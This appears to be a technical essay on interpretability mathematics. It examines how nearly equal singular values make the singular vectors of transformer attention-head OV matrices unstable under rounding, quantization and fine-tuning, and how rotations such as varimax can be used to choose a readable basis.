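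Two singular values are equal only if the weights satisfy two equations. For example, a symmetric matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(b, c)$ has equal eigenvalues only if $a = c$ and $b = 0$. Three equal values require five equations, and a head with all 64 values equal requires 2,079. Trained weights with no special structure will almost never satisfy even two equations exactly, so exact rotation freedom is mostly a limiting case. However, two singular values can easily come close together.

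### Nearly equal singular values

Take two components whose singular values are $s + d/2$ and $s - d/2$, so that $s$ is their average and $d$ the gap between them. Use their own directions as axes, and add a small perturbation that couples them with strength $e$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} s + d/2 & 0 \\ 0 & s - d/2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & e \\ e & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} s + d/2 & e \\ e & s - d/2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

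As long as both eigenvalues are positive, a symmetric matrix has the same read and write directions, and the leading one is the unit vector $v$ that maximizes $v^T M v$. With $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ this quantity is

$$v^T M v = s + \tfrac{d}{2} \cos 2\theta + e \sin 2\theta .$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2e}{d}, \qquad \sigma_{1,2} = s \pm \sqrt{\tfrac{d^2}{4} + e^2} .$$

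Before the perturbation, the leading direction was the first axis, at $\theta = 0$. The formula for its new angle contains $e$ and $d$ but not $s$. A perturbation can therefore be tiny compared with the matrix and still turn the vectors a long way, if it is not tiny compared with the gap. For $s = 10$ and $e = 0.05$, a perturbation of half a percent:

| Gap $d$ | Singular values before | Singular values after | Turn $\theta$ |
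|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11, 9 | 11.001, 8.999 | 1.4° |
| 0.5 | 10.25, 9.75 | 10.255, 9.745 | 5.7° |
| 0.1 | 10.05, 9.95 | 10.071, 9.929 | 22.5° |
| 0.01 | 10.005, 9.995 | 10.050, 9.950 | 42.1° |

The singular values hardly change in any row. For any matrix, Weyl's inequality limits the change in each singular value to at most the largest singular value of the perturbation, which is 0.05 here. So a researcher who checks only that the singular values are stable will miss the rotation of the singular vectors.

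Rotating the leading vector by 22.5° changes its token list considerably. The new vector is 0.92 times the old one plus 0.38 times the second, and every token's score is the same mixture of its two old scores. A token with a middling score on the first vector and a very high score on the second can move to the top. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a more extreme example, in which a perturbation changes the diagonal matrix with entries $1 + \epsilon$ and $1 - \epsilon$ into one with ones on the diagonal and $\epsilon$ off it. This perturbation also removes the gap between the diagonal entries, and the leading vector rotates by 45° however small $\epsilon$ is.

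Rotating both components by an angle $\theta$ while keeping their singular values changes the matrix by $d \sin\theta$, where $d$ is the gap between those values and the change is measured by the largest singular value of the difference. With a gap of 0.1, no rotation of the pair changes this head by more than 0.1, or about 1% of its strength. The exact matrix has one correct pair of directions, but an approximation accurate to 1% may not be enough to identify it.

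The same formula describes two components that swap rank during training. If $e$ stays at 0.05 while $d$ falls steadily from 2 to −2, the singular values come within 0.1 of each other at $d = 0$, then move apart without ever being equal. The leading direction turns from 1.4° to 88.6°, and about half of that turn happens while $d$ goes from 0.1 to −0.1. By the end, the component ranked first has nearly the direction that the component ranked second had at the start. Keller's count explains why singular values usually approach each other without becoming equal, because equality requires two conditions and a path that varies one quantity can't generally satisfy both.

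### The shared basis and the pairing

Perturbations of an OV matrix are rarely symmetric. Suppose the perturbation $E$ adds an amount $a$ of the first write direction when the head reads the second read direction, and an amount $b$ of the second write direction when it reads the first. (Changes on the diagonal only alter $s$ and $d$.) The block becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} s + d/2 & a \\ b & s - d/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e = \frac{a + b}{2}, \quad k = \frac{b - a}{2} ,$$

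where $e$ is the symmetric part of the coupling and $k$ the antisymmetric part. Let the write directions turn by $\alpha$ and the read directions by $\beta$. Multiplying out the SVD and comparing entries gives

$$\tan(\alpha + \beta) = \frac{2e}{d}, \qquad \tan(\alpha - \beta) = \frac{k}{s} .$$

The average of the two turns is the angle $\theta$ from the symmetric case, so the symmetric part determines the basis that the two sides share. The antisymmetric part rotates the write directions relative to the read directions by about $k/s$ radians, or $k/(2s)$ on each side. The formula for $\theta$ has the gap in its denominator, while the formula for this relative rotation has $s$, the full strength of the components.

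For example, if $s = 10$, $d = 0.1$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, then $e = 0.05$ and $k = -0.05$. The write directions turn by 22.4° and the read directions turn the same way by 22.6°, so the pairing between them is off by less than 0.3°.

The same split works for a group of any size $m$. Write the perturbation in the group's own directions as $F = U_g^T E V_g$, with symmetric part $S = (F + F^T)/2$. If all the singular values in the group were equal to $s$, the new read directions would be the eigenvectors of

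$$(sI + F)^T (sI + F) = s^2 I + 2s S + F^T F .$$

The first term has no preferred directions and the last is of second order, so $S$ determines the basis unless its eigenvalues are nearly equal. For the write directions, only the last term changes, to $F F^T$, so $S$ determines the same basis. If $S$ is zero, the antisymmetric part alone can rotate the pairing but does not determine the shared basis to first order.

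The factor $2s$ comes from a gap between eigenvalues. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* places $M$ and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks of a symmetric matrix whose diagonal blocks are zero. The eigenvectors of this matrix are $(v_k, u_k)/\sqrt{2}$ with eigenvalue $\sigma_k$ and $(v_k, -u_k)/\sqrt{2}$ with eigenvalue $-\sigma_k$. A perturbation has to mix these two families to rotate a left vector relative to its right vector, and for components of strength $s$ their eigenvalues differ by $2s$. Dopico and Moro, in *Perturbation Theory for Simultaneous Bases of Singular Subspaces*, prove general bounds for the left and right bases taken together.

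### Why a group's subspace is more stable than its vectors

In all these examples, the vectors rotated within the plane that the pair spanned, and the plane stayed fixed. A general perturbation also couples the pair to other components, so the plane can tilt. Measuring the tilt requires a distance that doesn't depend on the choice of basis. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* points out that subtracting one basis from another doesn't give such a distance, because two different bases of the same subspace have a nonzero difference.

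Principal angles are the usual measure of how far a subspace has moved. Let $V$ and $\hat V$ be matrices whose $m$ orthonormal columns span the old and new subspaces. The singular values of $\hat V^T V$ lie between 0 and 1, and the principal angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ are their arccosines. Rotating either basis doesn't change these angles. Let $\sin\Theta$ be the diagonal matrix of their sines. If $\|\cdot\|$ denotes a matrix's largest singular value and $\|\cdot\|_F$ the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then $\|\sin\Theta\|$ is the sine of the largest angle.

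The argument is simplest for a symmetric matrix $A$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and unit eigenvectors $v_j$. Let $A + E$ be the perturbed matrix, also symmetric, with eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $\hat v_i$. Since $E v_j = (A + E) v_j - A v_j$, taking the dot product with $\hat v_i$ gives

$$\hat v_i^T v_j = \frac{\hat v_i^T E\, v_j}{\hat\lambda_i - \lambda_j} .$$

This is the overlap between a new eigenvector and an old one. The group's subspace has moved only to the extent that old vectors *inside* the group overlap with new vectors *outside* it, and the squares of those overlaps add up to $\|\sin\Theta\|_F^2$. If $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between an old eigenvalue inside the group and a new one outside it, every denominator that matters is at least $\Delta$, and so

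$$\|\sin\Theta\|_F \le \frac{\|E\|_F}{\Delta} .$$

The result doesn't depend on the distances between members of the group, so they can be arbitrarily small or zero. It is one form of the 1970 Davis–Kahan theorem. The bound $\|\sin\Theta\| \le \|E\| / \Delta$ also holds if the group's old eigenvalues lie in one interval and all the new eigenvalues outside the group are at least $\Delta$ away from that interval. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) notes that the original theorem concerns subspaces to avoid the trouble with repeated eigenvalues.

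Because $\Delta$ mixes old and new eigenvalues, it is awkward to use when only the original matrix is at hand. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, replaced it with the distance $\delta$ from the group to the nearest other eigenvalue of $A$ itself, at the cost of a factor of two:

$$\|\sin\Theta\|_F \le \frac{2 \min\left( \sqrt{m}\, \|E\|,\ \|E\|_F \right)}{\delta} .$$

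For a single vector, $m = 1$ and $\delta$ is the ordinary gap.

An OV matrix is not symmetric, so it needs the corresponding theorem for singular vectors, which Wedin proved in *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition*. Take the $m$ largest singular values of $M$, and let $\Theta_U$ and $\Theta_V$ hold the principal angles between the old and new write subspaces and between the old and new read subspaces. If $\|E\| < \sigma_m - \sigma_{m+1}$, then

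$$\max\left( \|\sin\Theta_U\|,\ \|\sin\Theta_V\| \right) \le \frac{\|E\|}{\sigma_m - \sigma_{m+1} - \|E\|} .$$

Suppose a head has singular values 10.05, 9.95 and 2, followed by smaller ones, and is perturbed by any $E$ with $\|E\| \le 0.04$. For the leading singular vector alone, the bound is $0.04 / (0.1 - 0.04) \approx 0.67$, which allows a rotation of up to 42°. For the plane spanned by the first two left singular vectors, and likewise for the right, the bound is $0.04 / (7.95 - 0.04) \approx 0.005$, so neither plane can tilt by more than 0.3°. If $\|E\|$ grows to 0.05, the bound for the single vector reaches 1 and allows any angle, while the planes can still tilt by at most 0.4°.

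Groups in the middle of the spectrum need a different version, because this one covers only the largest singular values. Yu and colleagues give a bound for any consecutive run of components, from number $p$ to number $q$:

$$\|\sin\Theta_V\|_F \le \frac{2\,(2\sigma_1 + \|E\|)\, \min\left( \sqrt{m}\,\|E\|,\ \|E\|_F \right)}{\min\left( \sigma_{p-1}^2 - \sigma_p^2,\ \sigma_q^2 - \sigma_{q+1}^2 \right)} ,$$

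with the same bound for the write subspace. It is looser for weak components, roughly by the ratio of $\sigma_1$ to their own strength. It also needs care with OV matrices. Their statement treats the smallest nonzero singular value as having no neighbour below it. That can't be right for a matrix that ignores some inputs, since those inputs can mix with the ones it reads. For a GPT-2 medium head of rank 64, $\sigma_{65}$ should be zero in this formula.

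### When the bounds are too pessimistic, and when they are not

These bounds all allow for the worst perturbation of a given size, and random noise usually turns the singular vectors much less. If every entry of a $1024 \times 1024$ perturbation is an independent random number of typical size $\epsilon$, then $\|E\|$ is about $64\epsilon$, but the coupling between two given components is only about $\epsilon$. The formula for the pair uses the coupling, so it can predict a small turn where Wedin's bound permits any turn. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) derives sharper bounds for random noise and describes Wedin's as loose or even vacuous when the gap is small compared with the noise. If the perturbation is known, for instance because it came from rounding the weights, decomposing both matrices and measuring the angles is better than relying on any bound.

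The worst case can occur, though, even without any mixing. Yu and colleagues consider eigenvalues 3 and 1, and a perturbation that lowers the first to just under 2 and raises the second to 2. Neither eigenvector has moved, but their order has changed, so the "leading eigenvector" has turned by 90°. The perturbation is only slightly larger than half the gap. For the same reason, comparing component 3 of a head before and after fine-tuning can suggest a large change when two components have only swapped ranks. Matching components by direction would detect the swap. If a near-tied pair has actually rotated, matching wouldn't help, and one has to compare the subspaces or choose a common basis by some further rule.

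Grouping components also requires a large enough gap in the spectrum. Imagine a head whose 64 singular values run from 10 down to 3.7 in steps of 0.1, so that any boundary between groups has a gap of only 0.1. For a perturbation of size 0.05, Wedin's bound is vacuous for every leading group except the full set of 64, whose smallest singular value is 3.7 away from zero and whose subspace can tilt by at most 0.8°. The overlap formula predicts little mixing between distant components, so the top 32 would mostly exchange directions with the few components just below the cut. But there would still be no clear place to end the near-tied group.

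## Are the singular values of trained networks close enough for rotation to matter?

Millidge and Black's 2022 post plotted the singular values of one OV matrix from GPT-2 medium on a logarithmic scale. A commenter read nearly all of them as either about 10 or about 0. If so, the head's singular vectors would be thoroughly mixed together.

Millidge agreed with the mathematics but said that his plot was misleading. It included components after the 64th, whose singular values are zero apart from rounding error, and the steep drop there made the earlier values look flat. He replotted the 64 nonzero values and found that they decay roughly exponentially to about 0.6. He thought that none of them was close enough to its neighbours to cause the instability, and the spectra looked much the same across heads. But he didn't give the sizes of the gaps or of the perturbation he had in mind.

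### What an exponential decay implies

Suppose the 64 values fall from 10, the level the reader took from the plot, to 0.6 by the same factor $r$ at every step. Then $10\, r^{63} = 0.6$, so $r \approx 0.956$, and each singular value is about 4.4% smaller than the one before it. The starting value makes little difference: from 5 the step would be 3.3%, and from 20 it would be 5.4%. (The real values fell faster than this at the start, so the first few gaps should be wider and the others a little narrower.)

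The 4.4% gap is relative, but the formula for mixing, $\tan 2\theta = 2e/d$, uses the absolute gap $d$. In this model head, the absolute gap is 0.44 between the first two components and only 0.027 between the last two. A coupling of $e = 0.01$ rotates the first pair by 1.3° and the last pair by 18°. The even spacing on a logarithmic plot that Millidge pointed to therefore protects the strong components much better than the weak ones. A linear scale, which another commenter preferred for such plots, is better for this purpose because it shows absolute gaps.

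Real spectra are also less regular than those given by a formula. If the gaps fluctuate as they do in random matrices, the chance that a given gap is smaller than $x$ times the average is about $\pi x^2/4$ for small $x$. The smallest of 63 gaps would then typically be about a seventh of the average, which would put one pair of neighbouring singular values only 0.6% apart, even if a plot of the spectrum looked smooth.

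### Which perturbations are large enough

We can estimate how far perturbations would turn the singular vectors of this model head. In 32-bit arithmetic, a good SVD routine returns the exact singular vectors of a matrix that differs from the original by roughly a millionth of $\sigma_1$, or $10^{-5}$ here. Storing the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, changes each weight by about 0.15%. Rounding the weights to 16 evenly spaced levels, a simple form of 4-bit quantization, causes errors of about 12% of a typical weight.

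Rounding errors in the weights are close to random, so they mostly cancel when we project them onto two particular directions. Suppose the head splits its strength evenly between $W_V$ and $W_O$. The squared entries of each matrix then add up to the sum of the singular values, about 216, and a typical entry is $\sqrt{216/65536} \approx 0.057$. The rounding errors therefore couple two neighbours of strength $\sigma$ by about $0.057\sqrt{\sigma}$ times the relative error.

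| Perturbation | Coupling, first pair | Turn, first pair | Coupling, last pair | Turn, last pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding inside a 32-bit SVD | 0.00001 | under 0.01° | 0.00001 | 0.02° |
| Weights stored in bfloat16 | 0.0003 | 0.04° | 0.00007 | 0.1° |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.02 | 2.7° | 0.005 | 10° |
| An update with coupling 0.1 | 0.1 | 12° | 0.1 | 41° |

Millidge's reply therefore holds up well against rounding error and bfloat16. It is less secure against 4-bit quantization, which would turn the last pair by about 35° if its gap were a seventh of the average. The bottom row illustrates fine-tuning with a coupling equal to 1% of the leading singular value, though fine-tuning updates have no standard size. An update this large would also mix the weakest pair with several other components, because their singular values lie within 0.1 of each other.

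A later checkpoint of the same training run can differ by much more than 1%. A new training seed can't be treated as a perturbation, because nothing makes two networks trained from different random starting weights use the same coordinates for the residual stream. Even if the gaps between singular values are wide, the dot product between a direction in one network and a direction in the other is not very informative unless the two streams are aligned first.

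### The spacing in a random matrix

Before training, the weights are random numbers, and random matrix theory predicts their singular values. For a large $m \times n$ matrix, with $m \le n$, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the Marchenko–Pastur law places the singular values between

$$\nu_{\pm} = s\sqrt{n}\left(1 \pm \sqrt{m/n}\right).$$

A $1024 \times 1024$ matrix with entry variance $1/1024$ has $s\sqrt{n} = 1$, so its 1024 singular values lie between 0 and 2, with a mean spacing of about 0.002. The spacing grows from 0.0018 near 1 to 0.005 near 1.9. A coupling of 0.001 would rotate the singular vectors of a typical neighbouring pair near 1 by 24°. If the entries are Gaussian, the singular vectors also have random directions, so there would be nothing to interpret in them even if they were stable.

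A single head of GPT-2 medium has rank 64, so it needs a different baseline. The law gives singular values between 0.75 and 1.25 for a random $1024 \times 64$ output matrix on the same scale, and the same range for the value matrix. The nonzero singular values of their product must then lie between about 0.56 and 1.56, so neighbouring values differ by at most 1.6% on average. The decay that Millidge reported would make the relative gaps between a trained head's singular values nearly three times as wide.

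In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared trained weights with this law in the language models BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters) and Llama-8B. They decomposed whole weight matrices, such as the value matrix for all heads in a layer, so their results don't directly give the gaps in one head's OV matrix. They also included the MLP layers, which project the stream up to a wider vector and back down, separately at each token position.

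The query matrices departed from the law more than the attention-output matrices in all three models. In the tenth block of Pythia and of Llama, the query, key and value matrices all had singular values well above the upper edge, while the attention-output matrix stayed inside the predicted range. Some matrices also had singular values below the lower edge. In Pythia these were the MLP's up- and down-projections, and in Llama they included the key and value matrices, which aren't square. The smallest singular values are easy to overlook because people who compress models often discard them first.

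To test whether these outliers reflect something learned, Staats and colleagues collected the inputs to each matrix on ordinary text and computed the covariance matrix of those inputs. Its eigenvectors $f_j$ are the directions along which the inputs vary independently of each other. For each right singular vector they took the best match,

$$O_k = \max_j\, v_k^T f_j .$$

In BERT's up-projection, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. Random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions would typically reach about 0.12. The other matrices mostly followed the same pattern, with high overlap where the singular values departed from the law and little elsewhere.

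As printed, the formula has no absolute value. Both vectors have arbitrary signs, so a perfect match with opposite signs would count as a poor one unless the code corrects for this. The measure also compares single vectors, which makes a low overlap in the middle of the spectrum hard to interpret. The weights there may be random, or the matrix may act on meaningful directions with nearly equal strength, in which case the SVD would mix them and the overlap would also be low. High overlaps at the edges do not have this problem, since mixing would tend to lower them.

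The deletion experiments by Staats and colleagues depend less on the choice of basis. They sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups and set one group to zero in all matrices of a given type at once. Rotating the vectors inside a group does not change what this removes, so only mixing between groups could affect the result. In Pythia, removing the largest tenth of the values hurt the model's predictions the most. For the MLP matrices with outliers at the low end, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. A later version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

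Pythia's checkpoints also show how much a spectrum can change during training. In block 20, strong outliers appeared in the value matrix between steps 50,000 and 143,000. In block 10, the leading singular vectors of every matrix type overlapped with the activations by step 1,000, but the attention-output matrix later lost this overlap. The singular vectors for the down-projection's smallest singular values began to overlap with the activations only late in training. "Component 3" is therefore likely to change by far more than rounding error across these checkpoints.

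### Why two devices can give different vectors

TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, includes a tool for repeating Millidge and Black's analysis. Its documentation page, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, warns that "numerical instability means inconsistency across devices". The page doesn't say whether the vectors change sign or mix with each other. (It also warns that the library's default parameters do not reproduce the original results very well, which is a separate problem.)

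Judging by the estimates above, sign flips are the more likely cause. The tool returns ten vectors by default, and 32-bit rounding should rotate the leading singular vectors of an OV matrix by less than a hundredth of a degree. Sign flips can happen even when no singular values are nearly equal. Mixing would become likely if a user asked for more than 64 vectors from a head of GPT-2 medium, because all vectors after the 64th have singular value zero.

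An inaccurate routine is another possible cause. In a PyTorch forum discussion, *Torch SVD computation on mps has a large error compared to cpu*, a user decomposed a large random matrix, multiplied the factors back together and subtracted the result from the original. The difference was much larger on Apple's graphics processor (mps) than on the CPU. Neither a joint sign flip nor a valid rotation can explain this, since both leave the product unchanged.

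Anyone who gets different token lists on two devices can find the cause in three steps:

1. Multiply the factors back together on each device. If one product differs noticeably from the original matrix, that device's routine is inaccurate.
2. If both products are accurate, take the dot product between corresponding vectors. A value near −1 means a sign flip.
3. If the absolute value is well below 1, compare the subspaces of a group of neighbouring components. With $U$ and $\hat U$ holding the group's vectors from the two devices, the sine of the largest principal angle is $\|(I - UU^T)\hat U\|$, a formula given in *LoRA-TSD* (2026). If this is near zero, the vectors have only mixed within the group.

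### Intruder dimensions

Fine-tuning provides the most direct evidence about whether singular vectors remain stable. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of adapting a model to a new task. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and adds a trained product $BA$ whose rank $r$ is usually small.

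They decomposed each matrix before and after. For each of the ten leading left singular vectors $y_j$ of the fine-tuned matrix, they looked for the closest left singular vector $x_i$ of the original. They called $y_j$ an intruder dimension if even the best match fell below a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon .$$

Because the search covers all the original vectors, two vectors that only trade places in the ordering don't count as a change. LoRA produced many intruders, in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256 and in the smaller RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even with thresholds of about 0.6 to 0.9. At a threshold of 0.9, this means nearly every leading vector was within about 26° of an original one. The gaps between the top singular values in these models were evidently wide enough to prevent larger rotations during full fine-tuning.

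But the definition could count a harmless rotation as an intruder. Suppose fine-tuning mixes two near-tied vectors by 45°, so that $y_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Its cosine with each original vector is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, so a threshold of 0.8 would label $y_1$ an intruder even though it lies entirely in the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$. An even mixture of $m$ vectors has a best cosine of $1/\sqrt{m}$, so at a threshold of 0.5 this false alarm can occur only with at least five near-tied vectors.

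Shuttleworth and colleagues derive the same $1/\sqrt{m}$ in an appendix, including the two-dimensional case. They use it to explain how a vector can have low cosine similarity with every member of a complete basis, but do not apply it to near-tied groups.

But near-ties are unlikely to explain their main finding. In their example, an intruder has a cosine near zero with every original vector, and an equal mix of original vectors would need more than a hundred of them to bring every cosine below 0.1. Scaling down intruders also had a different effect from scaling down original vectors with similar singular values. In LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics with rank 256, they multiplied the top intruder's singular value in each matrix by 0.3. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, while the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's predictions on its original kind of text shrank by 33.3%. Scaling down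 the original vectors made that damage worse.

Their results further down the spectrum are more open to doubt. With a threshold of 0.5, full fine-tuning on some tasks produced more intruders than rank-1 LoRA among the last 20% of the singular vectors. For LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on code, the two methods gave similar distributions across the whole matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest this is because moving from ordinary language to code requires a large change. They may be right, but tightly spaced singular values would produce the same pattern, because a broad update would mix many neighbours. Comparing subspaces instead of single vectors could distinguish the two explanations.

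In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) scaled each LoRA update up and down to find the strength at which an intruder first appears, meaning that one of the ten leading singular vectors has a cosine below 0.5 with all the originals. A formula based on the original singular values and the update's largest singular value predicted this strength within a factor of two for 82% of the layers. With rank-256 updates at the strength actually used, the share of layers with intruders ranged from none in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral.

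Their work also gives indirect evidence about crowding at the top of the spectrum. The formula has to be evaluated slightly above $\sigma_1$, and they varied that point from 0.01% to 3% above it. This changed the predicted threshold by a factor of 22.7 in an artificial spectrum with half its values within 0.5% of the top, and by a factor of 1.9 in one with a sparse top. For five real language models, the median factor was between 2.2 and 2.4, which suggests that their leading values are not packed together. They had also hoped that Wedin's worst-case bound would usefully limit how far the leading singular vectors can rotate under a LoRA update, but on real spectra it did not.

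Training seeds matter less here than in training from scratch, because every run starts from the same original matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues found nearly the same number of intruders in RoBERTa across five seeds, and Xie and Alanwar found similar thresholds when they retrained two of their configurations with two more seeds each. These checks compared how many intruders appear and when, but not their directions.

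Later papers changed the test. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) takes the absolute value of the cosine, so an arbitrary sign can't create an intruder, but it still compares single vectors. *VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2025) compares each vector with a subspace instead. It keeps enough leading singular components of the original matrix to account for a chosen share of the sum of its squared entries, and lets $P$ project onto the span of the left singular vectors it kept. A unit vector $u$ from the span of the fine-tuned matrix's left singular vectors is an intruder if $\|Pu\|^2 < \epsilon$. The 45° mixture from before has $\|Pu\|^2 = 1$ when both original vectors are in the subspace, so it is no longer wrongly flagged as an intruder. If the cutoff keeps only one of them, $\|Pu\|^2$ drops to 0.5.

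The reason Wang and colleagues gave for the change was that reordering a network's hidden units can change the cosines without changing what the network computes, not that singular values can be nearly tied. They claimed that their definition avoids this problem, but in general it doesn't, because reordering the rows of only one of the two matrices also moves that matrix's subspace.

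## How can one basis be chosen when singular values are nearly equal?

The head with two singular values of 10 has one read plane, one write plane and a fixed pairing between them, but infinitely many bases describe them equally well. To pick one, a researcher has to add a criterion that doesn't come from the matrix, such as that each direction should involve only a few tokens or that the basis should resemble the one at an earlier checkpoint. Such a criterion can also help when the singular values are only nearly equal, because the basis that the SVD returns is then unstable.

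*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), a statistics paper motivated by language-model test results, gives two ways to fix a rotation. The first is to use the ordered eigenvectors, which are reliable up to sign if the gap between eigenvalues is large compared with the perturbation. The second is varimax, which relies on an assumption about the subject matter, here that each test question draws on only a few abilities.

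### Varimax rotation

Varimax comes from factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain many measurements, such as exam answers, by a few underlying abilities. Given an $n \times k$ matrix $U$, it finds the orthogonal $k \times k$ matrix $R$ for which the rotated matrix $W = UR$, with entries $w_{i\ell}$, maximizes

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{i\ell}^4 - \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{i\ell}^2 \Big)^2 \right] .$$

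For each column, this is the variance of the squared entries, which is large when a few entries are large and the rest are near zero. If the columns of $U$ are orthonormal, the second term is the same for every $R$, so varimax maximizes the sum of the fourth powers of the entries.

Suppose two tied vectors have the scores $(1, 1, 1, 1)/2$ and $(1, 1, -1, -1)/2$ on the tokens "book", "novel", "song" and "album". The fourth powers of these scores sum to 0.5. Rotating the vectors by 45° gives $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$ and, up to sign, $(0, 0, 0.71, 0.71)$, whose fourth powers sum to 1, the maximum. Varimax therefore gives one direction for books and one for music. The original basis, with one direction for both topics and one for the contrast between them, is equally accurate but less sparse.

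Varimax is one of several such criteria. In simulations, *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) found that quartimax, which uses only the fourth powers, gave more interpretable factors. For orthonormal singular vectors, the two criteria select the same rotation. But many programs first rescale each row of $U$ to length one. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) explains that this is meant to stop some features from dominating the result. With singular vectors, the rescaling would give a coordinate with small entries in the group's vectors as much influence as one with large entries.

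### When varimax recovers real factors

Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that rotated factors are meaningless only if they are Gaussian. Statisticians had long objected that no rotated factors could mean anything if every rotation fits the data equally well. A cloud of points with independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance looks the same from every angle. By a theorem of Maxwell's, no other distribution of independent variables has this property, so the data contain information about the true axes of non-Gaussian factors.

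Rohe and Zeng model a data matrix $A$ as random with mean $Z B Y^T$, where each row of $Z$ holds the factors for one observation. Varimax identifies the columns of $Z$, up to their order and signs, under four conditions:

- The rows of $Z$ are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The factors within a row are independent of each other.
- Each factor has variance one, which is only a matter of scaling.
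- Each factor is leptokurtic, meaning that its kurtosis (its fourth central moment divided by its squared variance) is above 3, the Gaussian value.

Sparse factors meet the last condition. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic if its fourth moment is finite. For example, a variable that is 1 in a tenth of cases and 0 otherwise has a kurtosis of about 8.1. But *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that two Gaussian factors are enough to make the rotation unidentifiable. In *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, Han and Zhang (2022) study when varimax works or fails as the number of factors grows and the excess kurtosis shrinks.

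With weights, it isn't obvious what should count as the observations. If we apply varimax to the entries of the singular vectors, the observations are residual stream coordinates, which are arbitrary, so the result has the same weakness as the sign rules based on those entries. It makes more sense to use token scores, or the dot products of a group's read directions with activations on real text. Neither is guaranteed to satisfy the four conditions. For example, the 50,000 tokens of a vocabulary aren't independent draws.

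Varimax returns a rotation even when the data have no preferred axes, so the result needs a check. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose diagnostics Rohe and Zeng revive, plotted pairs of factors against each other. If the points form streaks radiating from the origin, the axes belong along those streaks, but a round cloud gives no reason to prefer any rotation. The same plot would work for the token scores of two singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal.

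Rohe and Zeng applied varimax to a table of word occurrences in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. The leading principal components showed streaks at odd angles, and the rotation lined up the streaks with the axes. Rohe and Zeng first had to discard twelve of the first fifty components, which were dominated by a few outlying articles. Varimax uses fourth powers, which give outliers a lot of influence, so a token with an unusually large embedding could cause a similar problem.

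A commenter on Millidge and Black's post brought up latent semantic analysis, a related method that applies the SVD to a table of word counts by document. It also yields dimensions with recognizable themes, at least after a varimax rotation. Since simple word statistics can produce such themes, the commenter wondered whether finding them in a decomposition is weak evidence of "semantic processing". The comparison also suggests that the unrotated SVD may not give the most readable basis, even when its themes are real.

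### A related criterion applied to weights

Researchers have mostly used varimax and related methods on data and activations. *SCoCCA* (2026) describes a method that applies varimax to the principal components of image embeddings. *ICA Lens* (2026) uses independent component analysis to look for independent, non-Gaussian directions in the activations of language models.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) applied a kurtosis criterion directly to weights. The researchers rotated the weight vector of a single MLP neuron to raise the kurtosis of its token scores, while penalizing rotations that moved it far from the original. They then masked the tokens responsible for the high kurtosis and searched again, fifty times in all. Without an additional mask, the search drifted towards "glitch tokens", which are poorly trained tokens with extreme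 embeddings.

For each direction, a language model wrote a description and then examples that did or did not match it. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, 46% to 71% of the directions passed a test of whether matching examples activated the neuron more strongly than non-matching ones, compared with 17% to 25% by chance. This suggests that high kurtosis over tokens is a useful guide to meaning in weights. But FastICA, a standard algorithm that also seeks high kurtosis, did no better than chance on Gemma, so the details of the search matter. The rotation moves one vector through the whole residual stream, so the experiment doesn't show what the criterion would find inside a near-tied singular subspace.

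### What it costs to rotate components that are not tied

Varimax can rotate any set of singular vectors, tied or not. If we apply the same $R$ to both sides, the matrix is

$$M = U \Sigma V^T = (UR)\,(R^T \Sigma R)\,(VR)^T .$$

When all the singular values in the group equal $\sigma$, the middle matrix $R^T \Sigma R$ is $\sigma I$ and the rotated components still act separately. But take $\Sigma = \operatorname{diag}(3, 1)$ and rotate by 45°:

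$$R^T \Sigma R = \frac{1}{2} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

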